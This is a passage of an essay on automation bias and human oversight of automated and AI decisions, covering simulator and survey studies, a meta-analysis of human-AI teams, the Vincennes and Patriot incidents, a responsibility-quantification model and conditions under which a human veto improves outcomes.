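In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer that alerted them to important events, and everyone knew the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without a computer. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

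Cummings warned in 2004 that time pressure makes this worse, because people stop looking for contrary evidence once they have a computer's solution. She advised against high levels of automation for military command decisions unless the computer was perfectly reliable. A 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gives some support for this. They had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Pilots did better with an accurate decision aid than with none, but worse with an inaccurate one. The inaccurate aid did more harm when it recommended actions than when it only showed where the ice was.

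These studies were small, but Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The survey also varied how much testing or training the adviser was said to have had.

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it appropriately. A short course on AI might therefore make some operators less careful, though the survey compared people who already differed in knowledge and didn't test the effect of teaching them.

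The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation of performance.

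| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involved a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the human alone | −0.54 |

AI helped people considerably. When the AI was already better than the people, however, adding them usually did not help, and the combination did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone. This is the most direct evidence against the assumption that a human check improves a good machine's decisions.

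The meta-analysis gives only an average, though. Many of the experiments used members of the public on unfamiliar tasks, and few gave them training comparable to a pilot's. The average also gives little idea of what happens with rare, catastrophic errors, which are the main reason for keeping a human in charge of a weapon or a reactor.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use language models, which can explain their advice and answer questions about it. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. GPT-4o and two other models, working alone, named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases. They did no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. Some of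 those consulting the models left out important symptoms, and others did not use the model's correct suggestions.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake of following wrong advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half the doctors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI and were free to ignore the recommendations.

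In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier nine-country survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers think military education may be part of the reason but accept that they cannot prove it.

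Timing may also explain the result. Horowitz and Kahn had written up the public survey by June 2023, and the cadets took part almost two years later, when many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers filling in a questionnaire, without the noise and fear of the *Vincennes*'s control room. They may become good supervisors of AI, but the survey is weak evidence of how they would behave with a missile approaching.

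GPT-4o is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so none of this shows how well people would supervise those models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but people may miss a larger share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

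### How much of the decision is the human's

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure how much a human contributes to decisions made with a machine. Their measure is how uncertain the final decision remains once the machine's output is known. The human has contributed nothing if the output fully predicts the final decision, and the decision is entirely the human's if the output gives no information about it.

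They measure uncertainty as entropy. For a decision X whose possible outcomes have probabilities p(x), the entropy is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A choice between firing and not firing has an entropy of 1 if both are equally likely, and close to 0 if one is almost certain. If Y is the machine's output and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, then:

Human's share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

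Suppose half the objects a weapon detects are real targets, and its computer is equally likely to misclassify targets and non-targets. An ideal operator corrects all of the computer's mistakes and adds none.

| Computer is right | Operator overrides it, per 100 objects | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 25 times | 81% |
| 90% of the time | 10 times | 47% |
| 99% of the time | Once | 8% |

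The operator is perfect throughout, but the share falls from 81% to 8% because the computer leaves less to correct.

The example also shows a weakness in the model, which measures how much influence a person has but not whether they use it well. If the one object in 100 is an airliner, the operator with an 8% share has saved several hundred people. An operator who ignored the computer and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%.

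Real operators make mistakes too, so Douer and Meyer give both the human and the machine a sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else. They assume that the two rely on different evidence and that the operator combines it rationally. In their example, the human's share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and nearly to zero once it is three times as sensitive. The human's share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse, because the operator then has a reason to distrust even an accurate machine.

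If time is ignored, the share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. This is a major omission, because an operator who is too slow loses the chance to veto.

Douer and Meyer then tested the model on 60 students, in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). The students judged whether items from an imaginary factory were defective by the length of a rectangle, with advice from a computer that was right either 69% or 87% of the time. For half the students, the rectangles were so similar that a student working alone would have been right only about 69% of the time.

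With the better computer, the model predicted a share of only 12% for these weaker students. Their actual share was 46% because they kept overruling a machine that was better than they were. Together, the students and the computer did worse than the computer would have done alone. The stronger students, who were about as good as the better computer, improved on its performance.

The weaker students trusted the machine too little, while the Patriot crews trusted it too much. The students saw after every item whether they had been right, and they lost a point or two for a mistake. Perhaps people find it easier to trust their own judgment when their lives are not in danger.

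### Responsible for what the machine decided

An operator with very little influence on the outcome may still have to answer for all of it. Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties a person is accountable for, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on the outcome. Such an operator has full authority on paper but lacks the information to use it, which is a different problem from the one that worried ICAO, where machines block the people responsible for safety. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

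Human authority also did little to keep someone responsible in either accident. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed existing procedures. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the Pentagon also cleared the *Vincennes* crew, while acknowledging that they had made mistakes. The captain later received a medal for his period in command.

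In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the airliner. It could have paid them even if a computer had fired the missiles. Human authority therefore does not close the responsibility gap by itself, and a government can accept some responsibility even when no human had the last word.

### When to drop human oversight

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people are worst at supervising machines that are very reliable but not quite reliable enough. People stay alert when a machine is obviously poor, and a nearly perfect machine hardly needs a supervisor. With machines between these extremes, people grow complacent, and neither experience nor training reliably prevents it.

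They concluded that a machine should generally not make high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human expert. They argued that people can stop checking its decisions once it is close to perfect, because complacency then does little harm. For machines that fall short of this, they proposed splitting the task so that the machine handles only the parts it does almost perfectly and people do real work on the rest.

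Their main example is New Zealand's public accident insurer, which receives about two million claims a year. It designed a system that could approve simple claims automatically but could not reject any. Claims the system did not approve went to staff. As with a reactor trip, the machine could make only the decision that does less harm if it is wrong.

"Better than a human" is not quite the right test for removing a veto, though. Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time, and its operator cancels half of its wrong decisions and 2% of its right ones. In 1,000 decisions the operator prevents 50 mistakes and causes 18. If the machine improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same operator prevents five mistakes and causes about 20. More generally, if the machine's error rate is e, the operator catches a share c of its errors and wrongly cancels a share f of its correct decisions, the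 veto helps when:

e / (1 − e) > (f / c) × (cost of a wrong veto / cost of a machine error)

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this operator does more harm than good once the machine is wrong less than about 3.8% of the time. If a machine error is ten times as bad as a wrong veto, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. But c and f will not stay fixed. An operator who hasn't seen an error for a year will probably catch fewer of them.

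Defenders of oversight reply that accuracy is only one of its purposes. A court's ruling is legitimate partly because the public has given a judge the authority to make it. Someone who is refused a loan or a visa needs a person who can hear their objection and change the result. Unlike a machine, a person who may have to answer for a decision has a reason to take care over it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found some support for this in a 2000 study, in which people who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias.

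These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they seldom require a person to approve each decision as it is made. If a decision is reversible, people can appeal it afterwards. Deterrence works only on someone who could have acted differently, so punishing a Patriot operator who had seconds to decide would probably not make the next one more accurate. Holding senior officers to account for leaving a known fault out of the training might have changed something.

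A powerless human can also make a bad system look legitimate. Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement then lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who signs off on its results. Green would require the agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the oversight works. That seems right, and it would apply equally to weapons.

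### What makes the last word effective

A person's authority over a machine is likely to change outcomes for the better only under certain conditions:

- **Separate evidence.** The operator needs some way of knowing that the machine is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little to go on except Patriot's own classification. A second person looking at the same screen adds less than one might expect, because people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort.
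- **Enough time to check.** What counts is the time left after the operator has noticed the problem and found the relevant information. The *Vincennes*'s captain knew of the aircraft for about four minutes but spent most of them on the gunboats.
- **Relevant skill.** The operator must be good at the cases in which the machine is weak, and must stay good at them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth had fallen from 28% to 22%. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall.
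- **Knowledge of how the machine fails.** Patriot's operators needed to know how often its missile warnings were false, not only its overall accuracy.
- **Freedom to disagree.** An operator who expects punishment for every mistaken veto, and none for going along with the machine, will go along with it. The override must also take effect, as it did not for the pilot at Nagoya who pushed the nose down against his autopilot.

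Organizations can test whether these conditions hold. They can plant known errors among the real decisions, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest for AI companies, to estimate c. This also shows whether an operator who never overrides the machine is supervising an excellent one or has stopped paying attention, which is hard to tell from the number of overrides alone. To estimate f, organizations can check a sample of overrides and count how many were mistaken. An air-defence unit could do both in a simulator before relying on the veto in a war.
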